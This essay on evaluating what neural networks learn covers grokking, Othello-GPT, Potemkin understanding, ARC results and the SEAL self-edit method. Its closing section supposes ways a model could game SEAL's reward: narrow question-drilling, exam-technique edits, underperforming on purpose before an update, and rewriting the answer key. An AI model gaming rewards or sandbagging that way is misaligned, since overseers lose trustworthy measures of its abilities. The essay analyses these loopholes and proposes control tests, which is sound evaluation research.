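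### A network that learned to add

Researchers can sometimes see what a network has learned by examining its internal workings. In the best-known case, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so 55 + 71 = 126 comes out as 13.

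The network soon got every training example right by memorising them, but it did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The jump happened only when training also penalised large parameters, which favours a compact solution over memorising each sum.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure that the network had found. It represents each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers means turning through one angle and then the other. A full turn is 113, and the answer wraps round without any need for division. For numbers a and b, the network gives every possible answer c a score of roughly

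score of c = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers k, the speeds at which different circles turn. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle. For 55 + 71, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998 on a circle with k = 1, which is almost as good. On a circle with k = 40, it scores −0.61. Adding the circles together makes the right answer stand out.

They then tested the explanation by switching off parts of the network at different stages of training. They removed the parts that did the rotation to measure how well memory worked alone, then removed everything else to measure the rotation alone. The rotation had been forming gradually while accuracy on new sums was still low. Accuracy jumped suddenly later, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

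Training accuracy was 100% both when the network had memorised the sums and when it could calculate them, so that score could not show the difference. A test on new sums could, but only after accuracy on them had jumped. Looking inside the network revealed the change earlier and explained why its answers to new sums were right.

Researchers are still studying this network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines why training produces these circles from a random start, and attributes it to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of the network that happen to start in a good position come to dominate. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings can produce different circuits, and looks for a more general procedure those circuits share.

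Othello-GPT, a small language model, shows that a network can also keep track of a situation. It learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. The researchers left one opening out of its training, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and the model still made legal moves after that opening. They then trained small classifiers on the network's internal activity and could read off what was on each square. When they changed this internal record of the board, the model made moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

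The mechanisms in larger models are messier. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the total at about 92, others compute that it ends in 5 or in 95, and together they give 95. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough. A model can also contain a sound procedure and fail to use it. Some models have a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms can outweigh it when the premises are implausible. Finding the right circuit therefore shows that a model has learned something, but not that its next answer will depend on that circuit.

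### Good predictions without the law

Someone who knows nothing about gravity can still find an orbit easy to predict. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that learned from the paths of planets and predicted them accurately. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers gave it a small amount of data on a related task, predicting forces, and looked at how it extrapolated. If it had learned them, the forces it predicted should have obeyed Newton's law. Instead, the formula that best described those forces made no physical sense.

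One reply is that the model had no reason to learn about forces. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, a network trained to predict will learn a distinction only if it improves the predictions, and continuing a curve may have been enough to predict the orbits. Othello-GPT did need something like a board, because a single move can flip many pieces. This explains the failure, but it was still a mistake to take accurate orbits as evidence that the model had learned Newton's law. The test is also useful in practice, because models that did better on it learned related tasks better.

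*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap between defining a concept and using it. When a student correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, a teacher will usually assume that the student can recognise one. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts, then to classify, produce and edit examples of them. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time but often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

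People also misapply definitions they know, and a task can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the concept. A language model reads text in fragments and does not hear it, so it might misjudge a rhyme while understanding the scheme. But the gap appeared with every model and in every subject, which a few unfair questions cannot easily explain. The gap would also make sense if a model recalls a definition with one mechanism and applies it with another. An exam designed for people may not be valid for a model, because a model can be wrong in ways that no person would be.

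These results are from 2025, and models have since become much better at some kinds of unfamiliar problem. Beckmann and Queloz thought language models could apply principles from their training but usually struggled to work out new ones on the spot. Their evidence included ARC, a series of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. On the second version, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

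On ARC-AGI-3, where the solver has to explore an unfamiliar environment, Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. It is no longer reasonable to say that language models can't infer new rules. But the scores don't show how they do it, or whether Astra would pass the planet test.

### Rewarding an update for its effect

Solving a puzzle from examples in the prompt leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so the model has to start again in a new conversation. A correct answer about a passage in the prompt may also need very little processing, because many language models contain a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. To show that a passage has changed the model itself, researchers have to remove the passage from the prompt and then test the model on what it said.

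*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a method called SEAL that rewards this kind of change. The model writes a "self-edit", which contains training data for itself and training settings. A separate procedure uses the edit to update the model's parameters, and the updated model takes a test. If it passes, the system reinforces the writing of similar edits, so the reward depends on the effect of the update rather than on how good the edit looks.

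In one experiment, a model with about a billion parameters had to learn a rule from a few examples. For each training task it wrote 15 self-edits, each of which produced an updated model, and the researchers reinforced only the edits whose updated models gave the right answer. This training raised the share of edits that led to a correct answer on new tasks from 20% to 72.5%. With only the examples in its prompt, the model solved none of the tasks, so changing its parameters accomplished something that the context alone had not. Edits made with access to the best settings did better still.

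The important comparison for SEAL is between 20% and 72.5%, because both figures involve updating the parameters and only the quality of the edits should differ. A third figure, for the trained model without its edit, would make the comparison even more convincing by showing whether learning to write edits had also made the model better at the tasks themselves.

This kind of reward is harder to fake than a grade the model gives itself, but the model can still game it. Suppose a model reads a passage about a town's history and then earns reward for answering questions about it. It could write an edit that drills the most likely questions and leaves out everything else. It could also write one that improves its exam technique, for example by teaching it to give short answers in the expected format. Either edit would raise the score, but the second would teach the model nothing about the town.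 The reward also doesn't measure what an update destroys, such as knowledge of another town that the test doesn't cover.

Rewarding a model for how much an update improves its performance would create another loophole, because the model could do badly on purpose before the update. Learning-progress rewards have the same weakness when they don't penalize setbacks.

SEAL's model cannot change the test or its own update procedure, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the software around the model. If that software included the test, an edit could rewrite the answer key, much as EURISKO's H59 rewrote the record of which heuristics deserved credit.

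A control passage would show whether a higher score reflects only better exam technique. If an edit based on a passage about a different town raises the score just as much, the improvement did not come from the town's history. A stricter version would borrow from Højmark and colleagues, who gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. Researchers could give two copies the same history of an invented town, except that its bridge opened in 1904 in one version and 1911 in the other. Exam technique alone cannot make the copies give different dates once the passage is removed. If each copy can also say correctly, for its own version, whether a traveller could have crossed the bridge in 1908, it has done more than store a date.
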